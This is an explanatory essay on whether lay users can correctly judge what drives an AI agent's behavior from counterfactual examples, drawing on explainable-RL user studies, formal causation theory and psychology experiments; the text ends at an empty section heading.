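# Can non-experts tell what drives an AI agent's behavior from counterfactual examples?

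## What people are asked to judge, and what would count as reliable

A counterfactual example shows what an AI system would do in an altered version of a real situation. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems understandable, often design these examples for people with no training in machine learning. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual reasons, which are that the examples use everyday terms and change as few things as possible. Researchers hope that comparing two nearly identical cases will make the cause of a behavior clear, but experiments have to test whether people then name the right cause.

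Take a home robot whose owner asks for a mug. The robot reaches for a glass mug on the kitchen table, closes its gripper too early and drops it. A technician then plays the owner a simulated recording with the same kitchen and a mug of the same shape in the same place, except that this mug is ceramic. The robot carries it across the room without trouble. (The case simplifies one from Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, who used people's answers to such questions to retrain agents.)

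The robot is an agent, an AI system that chooses actions in a sequence of situations. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. A policy is usually a neural network, and this one turns camera images into movements of the arm and gripper. A feature is any property of the situation that could affect the action, such as the mug's material, its color, or whether a cat is on the table. The ceramic recording is the counterfactual example, and the two recordings together make a contrastive pair. After both recordings, the technician asks the owner, who is a lay user, or non-expert, which difference mattered.

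### Three kinds of relevance

"Mattered" is ambiguous. The owner might answer about the robot, about their own wishes, or about glass.

| Kind of relevance | Question about the mug | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the agent | Did the glass change what the robot did? | Running the policy on both versions and comparing its actions |
| Relevance to the task | Should the glass change what the robot does? | What the owner wants |
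| Relevance in the world | Does glass really make a mug harder to carry? | Physical facts, such as weight and friction |

Some notation separates these senses of relevance. Let *s* be the real situation, *s′* the copy in which only the material differs, and π the policy. Glass is relevant to the agent if π(*s*) ≠ π(*s′*). Let *u*(*s*) be the action the owner would want in *s*. Glass is relevant to the task if *u*(*s*) ≠ *u*(*s′*). Let *o*(*s*, *a*) be the outcome of taking action *a* in *s*. Glass is relevant in the world if the same action has different outcomes in the two situations, *o*(*s*, *a*) ≠ *o*(*s′*, *a*). The three inequalities concern different functions, and none follows from another.

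A feature can easily affect the outcome without affecting the agent's behavior. Suppose the gripper in the dropped-mug example had made exactly the same movements both times and the glass mug had slid out. The recordings would look much the same to the owner as if the gripper had moved differently, because the owner sees a fall and has to infer the movement behind it. A feature can also affect the agent's behavior without making the task harder. For example, a policy trained only on ceramic and metal mugs may misjudge a glass one that is just as easy to hold.

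Different people are in a position to know each answer. Anyone who can edit the robot's input and rerun the policy can test whether the glass changed its actions. The owner usually has no such access and depends on pairs that somebody else selected. But the owner is better placed to judge whether the glass is relevant to the task. An engineer with full access to the network still cannot tell whether the owner regards the glass object as a mug, and as Peng and colleagues point out, someone who thinks of it as a cup may want the robot to treat it differently. Whether glass is harder to carry can be measured. Most owners have handled glass for decades and may well be right about this, which makes it tempting to assume that the robot's policy also responds to the difficulty of carrying glass.

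The distinction also applies to systems that classify instead of acting. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) uses the stock example of a bank's system that turns down a loan and tells the applicant that an extra $1,000 of income would have changed the decision. That may be true of the model even if the extra income doesn't make anyone more likely to repay, or the bank shouldn't weigh it that way. If researchers ask only which feature "mattered", they can't tell whether an answer reflects a wrong belief about the model or a right belief about lending.

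### What a counterfactual example changes

In the mug pair, the technician changes the situation and leaves the policy free to respond. One can make such a pair by editing a chosen feature and seeing what the agent does, or by choosing a different action and searching for the smallest edit that produces it. The usual definition, which Gajcin and Dusparic adopt from work on classifiers, follows the search: given that a model made decision *y* for input *x*, how can *x* change so that the model outputs *y′* instead? A successful search always shows the viewer an edit that changes the action, whereas an edit chosen in advance may change nothing, which shows that the feature was irrelevant in that situation.

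Another kind of counterfactual changes the agent's action. The mug is still glass, but the technician makes the gripper close a moment later, and the mug doesn't fall. The owner learns what would have prevented the fall, but not why the policy closed the gripper early, because the technician overrode the policy at that point.

A third kind of counterfactual changes a whole sequence of actions. For example, the robot might have moved a chair, approached the table from the other side and then reached for the mug. *ACTER* (2024) presents a method for generating such sequences and reports a user study in which participants saw car crashes in a highway driving task, with explanations of them. Some explanations gave other actions that would have prevented the crash, while others only identified the actions responsible. This was the first user study of counterfactuals that change previous actions.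 Participants rated how satisfactory, useful or trustworthy they found the explanations, but these ratings don't measure whether participants correctly judged what drove the car's behavior.

The change made to create a counterfactual example is distinct from what the viewer sees. In the mug example, the owner watches two entire runs, each a long series of movements, but the technician altered only one fact about the starting situation.

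Gajcin and Dusparic argue that features are only one of the things worth varying. Their scheme has five possible causes of an agent's behavior (features of the state, the current goal, the preferred objective, an event, an expectation) and three things that might change as a result (a single action, a plan, the whole policy), which makes fifteen types. In one of their examples, a self-driving taxi takes a longer route because it is going to pick up another passenger, a goal that nobody could infer from the street alone. They consider counterfactuals about features best suited to simple, deterministic tasks with one goal, and they observe that the methods then available for agents varied only features. A contrastive pair can therefore omit the true cause. If the robot dropped the mug because it prioritized speed over care, pairs that vary only the objects on the table will not show this.

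### How researchers know the right answer

To mark a judgment right or wrong, a researcher has to know what drives the agent, but a neural network doesn't come with a list of the features it uses. Experimenters have therefore built agents or situations where they already know part of what drives the behavior.

One method is to hide an object from an agent by deleting it from the agent's input. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, did this with the arcade game Space Invaders and asked participants which of two agents was flawed. The researchers tried several flaws before finding a suitable one. When they hid half the screen, the agent played only in the half it could see, which anyone could spot. Hiding the barriers made no difference because the agent learned where they were. When the bullets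 were hidden, the agent spent most of the game sheltering under the barriers. The researchers could not train an agent to play well with the enemies hidden. Finally, they hid the agent's own ship. That agent needed 160 million game steps of training, but its average score nearly matched the normal agent's, and people could not tell which agent was flawed by watching the two play.

Blinding gives an unusually firm answer, because a policy cannot respond to the position of something that never reaches its input. It can also be used to check the examples. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) generated altered game images for a Space Invaders agent with this same flaw. In the images they present, neither of the two methods they compared moved the ship, though both sometimes did for the normal agent. However, blinding establishes only what the agent ignores, not which of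 the remaining objects it relies on.

Other researchers train several agents on different rewards, the numerical scores that an agent learns to maximize, and ask people to tell the agents apart. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so it learned to die quickly. Participants had to say which goal an agent was pursuing. The researchers know what they rewarded, but that doesn't establish what the policy learned. Towers and colleagues concede that their agents sometimes made moves that served their goals poorly, and a participant who reads such a move correctly could still be marked wrong.

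The remaining method, used in the mug example, is to let an agent learn a task, alter one feature, and see whether the agent now fails. Because everything else stays fixed, any failure is due to the altered feature, at least in that situation. This method comes closest to the definition of relevance to the agent. Peng and colleagues used it and also fixed the right answer about relevance to the task by telling participants what the imagined user wanted, for example any goal object or only one of a particular color. This makes the task somewhat less realistic, since outside the laboratory people consult their own wishes.

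### Four tests of reliability

Reliable judgment must at least match the right answer more often than guessing would. Random guessing is right 25 percent of the time when participants choose among four goals, and 50 percent when they choose between two agents. The chance rate is harder to define when they judge features. If the owner may tick any combination of five features, including none, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible answers, and a random one is right about 3 percent of the time. But an owner who assumes there is a single cause and picks it at random is right 20 percent of the time when that assumption holds. An accuracy of 15 percent is therefore better than the first kind of guessing but worse than the second. Fixed habits also distort scores, because someone who always answers "the material" will score well in any experiment where the material is usually the cause.

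Accuracy should also be higher than people reach by watching the agent behave normally. An owner who has seen only the fall may already suspect the glass, in which case a correct answer after watching the ceramic recording doesn't show that the recording helped. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend that every study include a condition without any explanation. Olson and colleagues chose a flaw that ordinary play did not reveal, so participants had little besides the counterfactual examples to go on. This helps isolate the effect of the examples, but only for this unusual kind of flaw.

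One natural test of understanding is to ask what would have to change for the agent to act differently, but a counterfactual explanation commonly contains the answer, a problem Gyevnar and Towers also describe. An owner who has just watched the glass and ceramic recordings and answers "the material" may only be repeating what the recordings showed. A harder test is to have the owner predict new cases, such as whether the robot will drop a glass vase or a clear plastic mug. How well people predict a system's output on new inputs, after seeing examples or explanations, is called simulatability.

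Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If someone is 80 percent sure of each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct. Studies seldom collect percentages. Towers and colleagues, for instance, used a five-point scale from "Very Unconfident" to "Very Confident", which can show whether accuracy rises with confidence but not exactly how far the two diverge. Calibration is useful even when accuracy is modest, because an engineer could act on the confident answers and discard the rest. Without it, an explanation may do harm. Gyevnar and Towers warn that strong false beliefs about an agent can leave people worse off than if they had seen no explanation.

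The last test is whether people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 owners each have a 60 percent chance of answering a two-way question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority will then be right about 98 percent of the time. But if the same misleading cue determines everyone's answer, all 101 will be wrong, and the majority will be no more accurate than one person, however many people are asked. With four options, a correct answer chosen by 35 out of 100 people wins the vote if the other 65 are spread evenly across the wrong options, but loses if 40 of them choose the same one. This can happen in practice. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals when people saw one type of explanation.

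### How few studies have tested users

Most methods for producing counterfactual examples have never been put through any of these tests. Keane and colleagues reviewed 117 papers on counterfactual explanation and found that only 36 of them, or 31 percent, included a user study. Only 25 papers tested the specific method they proposed, and only seven of 100 distinct methods had been compared with another method in a user study. The share of papers with user studies was falling as the field grew. Keane and colleagues also judged many of the existing studies weak because they had few participants or used unsuitable statistics. The studies that found a general benefit used examples with a single changed feature, so they provide little evidence about what people do when several features differ at once.

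The record for agents is similar. Towers and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Milani and others that found user studies in 16 of 74 papers (22 percent) on explaining reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind most game-playing agents. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, covered papers up to 2024 and found user studies in 55 of 238 (23 percent). Saulières drew on the earlier review, among others, so the two figures are not independent, but the larger sample gives no sign that the smaller one was unrepresentative.

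Even these counts overstate the evidence on accuracy, because a paper that only asks participants how clear or satisfying an explanation was still counts as having a user study. Such questions are common in studies with participants, according to Gyevnar and Towers.

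## What a counterfactual example can prove in principle

An owner who misjudges what drives a robot may have reasoned badly or seen too little evidence. To tell which, we need to know what a viewer who made no mistakes could conclude from the same contrastive pairs. A single pair can prove that a feature is relevant to the agent, but almost never that one is irrelevant.

### The but-for test

When we compare two examples that differ in one feature, we apply the same test as courts that ask whether the victim would have been harmed but for the defendant's action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. Unlike a court, which can only imagine what would have happened if the defendant had acted otherwise, a technician can swap the mug in the simulator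 and run the policy again.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) states the test formally. *X* = *x* is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and setting *X* to some other value *x′* would have prevented the outcome. If the outcome is the robot's action, this is the condition for relevance to the agent, π(*s*) ≠ π(*s′*).

Halpern also distinguishes claims about particular events ("the faulty brakes caused this accident") from general claims ("smoking causes lung cancer"). A contrastive pair supports the particular claim that the glass changed what the robot did in this kitchen, but an owner needs a general claim to predict what the robot will do tomorrow.

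### The smallest edit that changes the action

If nobody knows which feature to test, a program can search for one. It looks for the altered situation *s′* that solves

minimize Σᵢ 1[*sᵢ* ≠ *s′ᵢ*], subject to π(*s′*) = *a′*

where *sᵢ* is the value of feature *i*, *a′* is the target action, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they don't. The sum is the number of changed features. Researchers call this number sparsity, and by the convention in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) a lower number means that fewer features changed.

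Peng and colleagues adapted this formula to whole sequences of actions. Their target is a demonstration by the user, and an edit to the situation works if the policy's action then lies within a small distance ε of the user's at every time step. Their program tries every available edit and returns a smallest one that works, though they acknowledge that more than one edit may work.

### Counting the policies that remain

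Suppose the robot registers only three yes/no features: whether the mug is glass (A), whether a cat is on the table (B) and whether the mug is red (C). It can either fetch the mug or wait. These features make 2³ = 8 possible situations, and a policy assigns one of the two actions to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible policies.

The technician shows the owner what the robot does with a white glass mug and no cat, and then with a white ceramic mug and no cat. The owner now knows the action in two of the eight situations. In each of the other six, either action is still possible, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible policies.

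Suppose the robot waits when the mug is glass and fetches it when the mug is ceramic. All 64 remaining policies depend on the material, because nothing else changed. A policy that ignores the cat is a rule about material and redness alone, so it has four cases. The pair fixes the robot's action in the two cases with white mugs and leaves two options in each case with a red mug, so only 2² = 4 of the 64 policies ignore the cat. The other 60 depend on it in at least one case. Likewise, 60 of the 64 depend on redness, and only one depends on the material alone.

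An owner who answers "the glass, and nothing else" has gone beyond the evidence, because the pair supports only "the glass, at least in this kitchen." If the robot also responds to cats, a researcher who marks that second answer as incomplete is penalizing the owner for missing something the owner couldn't have learned from the pair.

Now suppose the robot waits both times. A policy that ignores the material can depend only on the cat and redness, which gives four cases, and the pair has settled one of them. That leaves 2³ = 8 policies that ignore the material, and 56 that use it in some other context, perhaps only when there is a cat. Further pairs in which the robot's action stays the same narrow down the remaining policies slowly.

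| Contexts in which changing the material changed nothing | Policies remaining | Remaining policies that use the material |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 56 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

One pair can prove relevance, but proving irrelevance takes all four contexts, which means watching the robot in all eight situations. With *n* yes/no features the number of contexts is 2ⁿ⁻¹, or 524,288 for twenty features. Features with more than two values make it worse, since a robot that treats glass and ceramic alike may still treat metal differently. (Data augmentation also relies on judgments of irrelevance, but those concern the task.)

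These counts are not probabilities, because training makes some policies more likely than others. If all 256 policies were equally likely, "56 of 64" would mean an 87.5 percent chance that the material matters. A viewer's assumptions may also rule out most policies. For example, if the owner assumes that the robot uses exactly one feature, only six policies are possible before the owner sees a pair. A pair that changes the action then narrows them to one, and a pair that leaves the action unchanged narrows them to two, neither of which uses the material. Under that assumption, a single pair with no change in action proves that the material is irrelevant, but the pair does not support the assumption itself.

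Full access to the policy doesn't remove the difficulty. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that a feature is necessary to a particular output exactly when changing it alone can alter that output, so one such change is enough to prove the feature necessary. They also consider finding the smallest set of features that determines the output in every situation, which would make all other features irrelevant. This task is coNP-complete even for linear models, which add up weighted features, so no method can solve it quickly in every case unless P = NP.

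All of this assumes that the policy always takes the same action in the same situation, but some policies choose partly at random. If a robot waits half the time whatever the mug is made of, single runs with glass and ceramic will differ half the time by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains how the philosopher David Lewis revised the but-for idea for such cases. In his version, the effect would have had a much lower chance of occurring without the cause. To apply this, the technician has to run each version many times or read the probabilities from the network.

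### When each of two features is enough

Suppose the robot's policy is to wait if the mug is glass or if there is a cat, and this kitchen has both. The technician replaces the glass mug with a ceramic one, and the robot still waits because of the cat. The technician then puts the glass mug back and removes the cat, and the robot still waits because of the glass. Neither feature passes the but-for test, although together they fully explain why the robot waits.

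In Halpern's version, an arsonist's match and a bolt of lightning would each have been enough to start a forest fire. His modified definition treats the two together as the cause and each as part of it. Courts also depart from the but-for test in such cases. If two culpable defendants each did enough to cause the harm alone, both are liable, even though the harm would still have happened if only one of them had acted.

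The smallest edit that gets the robot to fetch the mug now changes two features. An owner who sees only the original and edited images can't tell whether both changes were needed. But an owner who also knows that the program tried each feature change alone, and that none worked, can conclude from the same images that both were. This owner knows the robot's action in five situations instead of two: the original, the three single changes and the double change. Only eight policies fit those five actions, and all eight use both the material and the cat.

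Another approach is to keep a feature fixed and vary everything else. Bassan and colleagues define a sufficient reason as a set of features whose current values guarantee the output, whatever the other features are. The technician could show the robot waiting for a glass mug in all four combinations of cat and color, which would establish that glass alone is enough to make it wait.

The case is harder when one cause acts before another can. In Halpern's standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Her throw fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. A robot could work the same way if it checked for a cat first and examined the mug only if it found none. In a kitchen with a cat and a glass mug, it would wait because of the cat and never examine the mug.

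No edit to the kitchen can reveal this, because the robot acts in all eight situations as it would if it had weighed both features at once. Halpern solves the problem by holding an intermediate step at its actual value, here the fact that the robot never examined the mug, and then removing the cat. The robot would now fetch the mug, so the cat was the cause. But running that test requires intervening inside the system. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues point out in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) that counterfactual explanations use plain but-for reasoning and therefore miss both kinds of case.

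### When features matter only together

The robot might instead wait only when the mug is glass and a cat is present. In a kitchen with both, either switching to a ceramic mug or removing the cat makes the robot fetch the mug, so both features pass the test. An owner who sees only the ceramic version may conclude that the robot avoids glass, but it would fetch a glass mug if there were no cat.

In other cases, even the direction of the effect depends on context. For example, a robot might be able to detect a mug only if its color differs from the table's. On a white table, it waits when the mug is white and moves when the mug is red. On a red table it does the opposite, so an owner who inferred from the first table that the robot prefers red would be wrong.

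*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) describes a program that recommends outings. On a freezing day, it picks the cinema for a friend who likes reading. If the friend liked skiing instead, it would pick the mountains. This is true, but on a mild day the program sends skiers to the cinema too. The paper calls a change "credulous" if it alters the recommendation in the case at hand, and "sceptical" if it does so in every context. It shows that nearly all existing methods produce credulous explanations. It also proves that no method that only proposes new feature values can supply a sceptical explanation for every input, because sometimes none exists, so designers can't simply require explanations that always generalize.

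### When an edit changes several things

Suppose the technician replaces the glass mug with a ceramic one, the cat leaves at the same time, and the robot goes from waiting to fetching. Without further information, 64 policies remain. All of them use the material or the cat, but four ignore the material and another four ignore the cat, so the pair doesn't prove that either one in particular matters.

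The technician can settle part of the question with one more run, showing the ceramic mug with the cat still there. If the robot fetches the mug, the material made the difference. If it waits, then removing the cat made the difference once the mug was ceramic. Either way, the owner has proof that one feature is relevant, but not that the other is irrelevant. Halpern's definition similarly requires that a cause contain nothing superfluous. Otherwise, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, "dropping the cigarette and sneezing" would count as a cause too.

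Whether a change counts as a single change depends on how one describes the scene. Replacing glass with ceramic also removes transparency and reflections, and a policy that works from camera images could be responding to either. The explanation "the material" is then correct at the technician's chosen level of description, but it would mislead an owner who used it to predict what the robot does with clear plastic. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the general problem that anyone who imagines an alternative has to decide what to hold constant and what to let vary.

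### Validity and realism

So far the recordings have shown what the robot actually does. Some methods instead generate an altered image and label it with the action the agent supposedly takes there. Such an example is valid if the agent actually takes that action when given the image. A method's validity is the share of its examples that are valid.

A method can enforce validity by running the policy on every candidate and discarding any that don't lead to the intended action, as *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) does. A generator without that check may produce examples that don't. *Counterfactual State Explanations* used a generator that learned only indirectly to change the agent's action, and *GANterfactual-RL* attributes the method's frequent failures to this. The measured rates appear later, with the experiments in which people name features.

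When the robot has only two possible actions, an invalid example misleads the owner. Suppose the label under the ceramic mug is "fetches", but the robot would actually wait. Then the material made no difference in that context, which is the opposite of what the pair shows. An owner who trusts the label is left with 64 candidate policies, none of which is the robot's real one. With more than two actions, the robot might do some third thing, so the owner can't tell whether the edit mattered.

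An owner who knows nothing about a method's validity should ignore the label. The original recording still fixes one action, which leaves 128 policies, but the pair no longer provides evidence about the material. If the owner knows that 70 percent of such examples are valid, and has no other reason to trust or doubt this one, they should be 70 percent confident in the label. More examples help only to the extent that their errors are independent, and a generator that mishandles glass once may well do so every time.

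A counterfactual example must also be realistic. *NICE* (2021) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant whose counterfactual explanation is to wait until age 140. A common measure of realism is the average distance from the altered case to its nearest neighbors in the training data, but Gajcin and Dusparic found no agreement on what makes a case realistic. Some methods measure the distance to the nearest real case, while others measure how densely real cases lie along the path to the altered one.

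If an unrealistic example is valid, it still proves that the feature matters in the situation depicted. But neural networks can behave arbitrarily on inputs unlike their training data, so the result may not hold in any situation the robot will meet. Considering only realistic situations also makes irrelevance easier to prove. In a household without a cat, only two of the four contexts occur, so two pairs are enough to show that the material makes no difference there.

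These requirements can conflict. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that rejects a 25-year-old applicant with an income of €25,000. The model would approve a 70-year-old with the same income, or a 35-year-old who earned €65,000. The 70-year-old differs from the applicant only in age, but the 35-year-old is closer overall once income and age are on comparable scales. A method that minimizes the number of changes would therefore choose the 70-year-old, whose age the applicant would take 45 years to reach.

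### How the choice of pairs steers the conclusion

Even when every pair is valid and realistic, whoever selects the pairs has a lot of control over what viewers conclude. Suppose the robot waits whenever there is a cat, and otherwise waits only for mugs that are both red and glass. Each of these three features can be changed under four combinations of the other two, so there are twelve possible pairs that differ in a single feature.

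| Feature changed | Pairs in which the action changes | Pairs in which it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Glass or ceramic | 1 | 3 |
| Cat or no cat | 3 | 1 |
| Red or white | 1 | 3 |

A technician can make the material look decisive by showing the one pair in which it changes the action, or irrelevant by showing the other three. Even a careful owner who has seen those three can't rule the material out, because they haven't seen the pair in which it changes the action. The technician could also make the cat look irrelevant with a single pair, although the cat affects the action in more contexts than anything else does.

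A search for the smallest edit that changes the agent's behavior leaves out all edits that have no effect on it. Viewers may notice that some object stays the same in every example and infer that the agent ignores it. *GANterfactual-RL* describes this as the clue that helped people spot an agent blind to one object. It is reasonable evidence but not proof. If changing the material and removing the cat would each change the agent's behavior, a program that always tries the material first will never remove the cat, and viewers may wrongly infer that the agent ignores the cat.

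A pair can also be true but unrepresentative. Gajcin and Dusparic imagine an agent that needs a key to open a door and strongly prefers the blue key to the red one. An example in which it has picked up the red key and heads for the door may be valid, but the agent would hardly ever take that route.

Hinns and colleagues illustrate deliberate selection with a fictional lender, Bob, who turns down an applicant named Alice. Bob truthfully tells her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. But a single change, being male, would also have got her the loan, and Bob had said that he preferred explanations with fewer changes. Hinns and colleagues define an explanation as cherry-picked if it isn't the top-ranked one under the provider's real criterion. A provider can hide this by announcing a different criterion afterwards. In another example, the explanation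 with the fewest changes involves gender, but one that leaves gender unchanged ranks first under a standard measure of overall distance. Hinns and colleagues found that auditors could hardly detect such selection even with full access to the procedure, because ordinary differences between methods and settings often affected the explanations more than the cherry-picking did.

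## Psychology experiments on causal judgment and its biases

People, including the robot's owner, judge causes using habits they learned from watching objects and other people, rather than by working through 256 possible policies. These habits work well in simple physical scenes.

### Imagining the scene without the cause

Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, showed people short animations of colliding balls. Ball A hits ball B, which then rolls through a gate or misses it. According to their model, people decide whether A caused B to go through by imagining the scene without A and working out where B would have gone. This is the but-for test again, except that people run it in their heads and may be unsure of the answer. The model therefore uses a probability:

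P(*e′* ≠ *e* | *S*, remove(A))

Here *e* is the actual outcome, *e′* is the outcome without A, and *S* is what actually happened. To estimate the probability, the researchers simulated each clip 1,000 times without ball A, nudging B's direction slightly at random at each step. If B went through the gate in the real clip but missed it in 750 of the simulations, the model would assign a 75 percent probability to A being the cause.

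In a preliminary study with 18 clips, 41 people judged whether ball B would have gone through the gate without ball A, and another 41 judged whether A had caused or prevented the outcome. The average answers of the two groups correlated at 0.96. But the balls also moved differently from clip to clip, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that people imagine alternatives. The next experiment, with 82 participants, therefore included pairs of clips with identical movements. In one pair, A knocks B through the gate in both clips, but one clip also has a brick that would have blocked B's original path. People said that A caused B to go through in the clip with the brick, but not in the other clip, where B would have gone through anyway.

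*Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes an experiment that tracked people's eyes as they watched such clips. When people were asked about causes, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements before the collision landed near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 8 percent when they were asked only where B ended up. Another of Gerstenberg's papers, *What would have happened?*, used a block that sometimes moved in front of the gate. It found that causal judgments follow what people believe would have happened, given how events actually unfolded, rather than what they would have predicted in advance.

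People also use more than the but-for test to judge causes. In one clip, which works like the case of Suzy's and Billy's rocks, ball A knocks a resting ball into the gate just before ball B would have, and people give A the highest possible ratings. The model partly captures this with a second test of whether a small change to the cause would have altered exactly how or when the outcome happened. Gerstenberg acknowledges that the model still doesn't explain why the ratings are so high.

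Viewers in these experiments can see the collision and have long experience of how balls roll. But the robot's owner can't see the computation that led the robot to wait for the cat, and has no experience of how neural networks respond to images. A contrastive pair helps by showing the alternative outcome, which the owner would otherwise have to imagine. To predict what the robot will do with a vase, though, the owner still needs some mental model of the policy, and may base it on what they know about physics or people. Gerstenberg notes that researchers have so far applied the simulation model only to scenes with a few objects or agents over a short time.

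### Unusual events look like causes

A forest fire needs oxygen as well as a match, but people name the match as the cause because oxygen is always there. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, distinguish two ways an event can be abnormal: it can be rare, or it can break a rule about what ought to happen. In a well-known story, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and the receptionist later has none to take a message with. People tend to say the professor caused the problem if only assistants may take pens. They are less inclined to say so if professors may take them too, even though the professor and the assistant act the same way in both cases.

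Icard and colleagues predicted that this preference would reverse if either event alone was enough to cause the outcome. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room and set off a motion detector. Depending on the version, the detector needs two people or only one, and Billy is or isn't supposed to be there. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. A second experiment used rare events instead of forbidden ones. After excluding people who failed comprehension checks, the researchers analyzed 426 answers in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

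| What the outcome required | Type of abnormality | Mean rating if the event was normal | Mean rating if it was abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | Forbidden | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Either event | Forbidden | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Both events | Rare | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Either event | Rare | 4.67 | 3.89 |

They propose that people more readily imagine what is normal. If an event is abnormal, people mostly imagine it not happening and ask whether the outcome would still have occurred. If it is normal, they mostly imagine it happening and ask whether it would have been enough to produce the outcome. Let *p* be the normality of the event and *q* that of the other event, each between 0 and 1. The event's causal strength is then (1 − *p*) + *pq* when the outcome requires both events, and *p* when either is enough.

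Suppose the robot waits only if the mug is glass and the cat is on the table. The owner regards glass mugs as normal (0.9) and a cat on the table as abnormal (0.1). The formula gives the cat a strength of 0.99 and the glass only 0.19, although removing either would make the robot fetch the mug. If the robot instead waits when either one is present, the cat scores 0.1 and the glass 0.9. The owner would therefore tend to name only one of the two features that matter, and which one would depend on what they consider normal. If the owner thinks cats shouldn't be on tables, that opinion would also affect their judgment of what drives the robot.

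Some psychologists think people name the wrongdoer because they want to assign blame, or because they take "caused" to mean "was responsible for". Icard and colleagues reply that blame can't easily explain why a wrongdoer seems less of a cause when either act alone would have been enough to cause the outcome. Knobe, Icard and other colleagues later tested 1,008 people and confirmed two further predictions of the model, including that breaking a norm raises a person's causal rating more if the other person breaks one too.

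The preference for abnormal causes can also be sensible. Hitchcock and Knobe, in *Cause and Norm* (2009), argue that we don't need the concept of an actual cause for prediction or rational deliberation, and that the influence of norms is a clue to its purpose. On their account, we use the concept to pick out what it would make most sense to change. "The cat" is therefore a useful answer for an owner who wants the mug fetched, but an incomplete one for an engineer who wants to know what the policy responds to. What is normal for the owner may also be abnormal for the policy, for example if glass mugs fill the owner's cupboards but are missing from the robot's training data.

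### What people change when they imagine a different outcome

Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine being relatives of Mr. Jones, the victim of a fatal car accident, and to complete an "if only" sentence about it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's survey of research on how people explain events, reports that most of those who read that Jones had taken an unusual route home imagined that he hadn't. When participants imagined being the family of the teenager whose truck hit Jones, they more often changed something the teenager did. The survey lists abnormality, intention, timing and controllability as the main influences on what people imagine happening differently.

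In *The Temporality Effect in Counterfactual Thinking about What Might Have Been*, Byrne, Segura and colleagues (2000) studied how the order of events affects which one people imagine changing. In their story, two players win a prize if they pick cards of the same color. The first picks black, the second picks red, and both lose. People tend to think that the pair would have won if the second player had picked black, although a red card from the first player would have worked just as well. This tendency disappeared when a technical hitch stopped the game after the first pick and the first player then chose a different card. The result is encouraging for contrastive pairs because the hitch showed people an alternative to the earlier event, and a counterfactual example also shows people an alternative.

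*Event Controllability in Counterfactual Thinking* (Girotto, Legrenzi and Rizzo, 1991) used a story about a man who is delayed several times on his way home and arrives too late to save his wife. When people imagined how things could have gone differently, they mostly changed his decision to stop at a bar, not the delays he couldn't have avoided. But this pattern may depend on reading a story. In *Postdecisional Counterfactual Thinking by Actors and Readers* (2007), Girotto and colleagues had some people attempt a problem and fail, while others only read about someone doing so. Readers imagined the person choosing a different problem, whereas those who had failed imagined changes to features of the problem itself.

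A robot's owner is in the reader's position, because the owner is not the one acting. If the robot drops a mug after a minute of movement, the owner may look for the cause in its last few movements, or in something it chose to do, and overlook where a chair stood at the start. The technician's choice of pairs then matters even more, because viewers may not think to ask for a pair in which the chair's position changes.

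The changes that people imagine can also differ from the causes they name. Mandel and Lehman (1996), in *Counterfactual Thinking and Ascriptions of Cause and Preventability*, returned to the story of Mr. Jones. People focused on what Jones did, such as taking the unusual route, when asked how the accident could have turned out differently, but on the teenager's dangerous driving when asked what caused it. Their answers about how to prevent the accident were more like their "if only" thoughts than their answers about its cause. Mandel later proposed that people undo an event that was necessary for the outcome but name as its cause an event that was sufficient in the circumstances. Gerstenberg and colleagues accept that the two judgments can differ, but argue that judging sufficiency also requires imagining alternatives, in which the other causes are absent.

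Researchers therefore can't treat "what caused the robot to drop the mug?" and "what would have prevented the drop?" as the same question. An owner might answer "a clumsy gripper" to the first and "using a ceramic mug" to the second without being confused. A contrastive pair is directly relevant only to the second question. If an experimenter asks about causes and marks "a clumsy gripper" wrong, the error comes partly from the question's wording.

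### A preference for single causes

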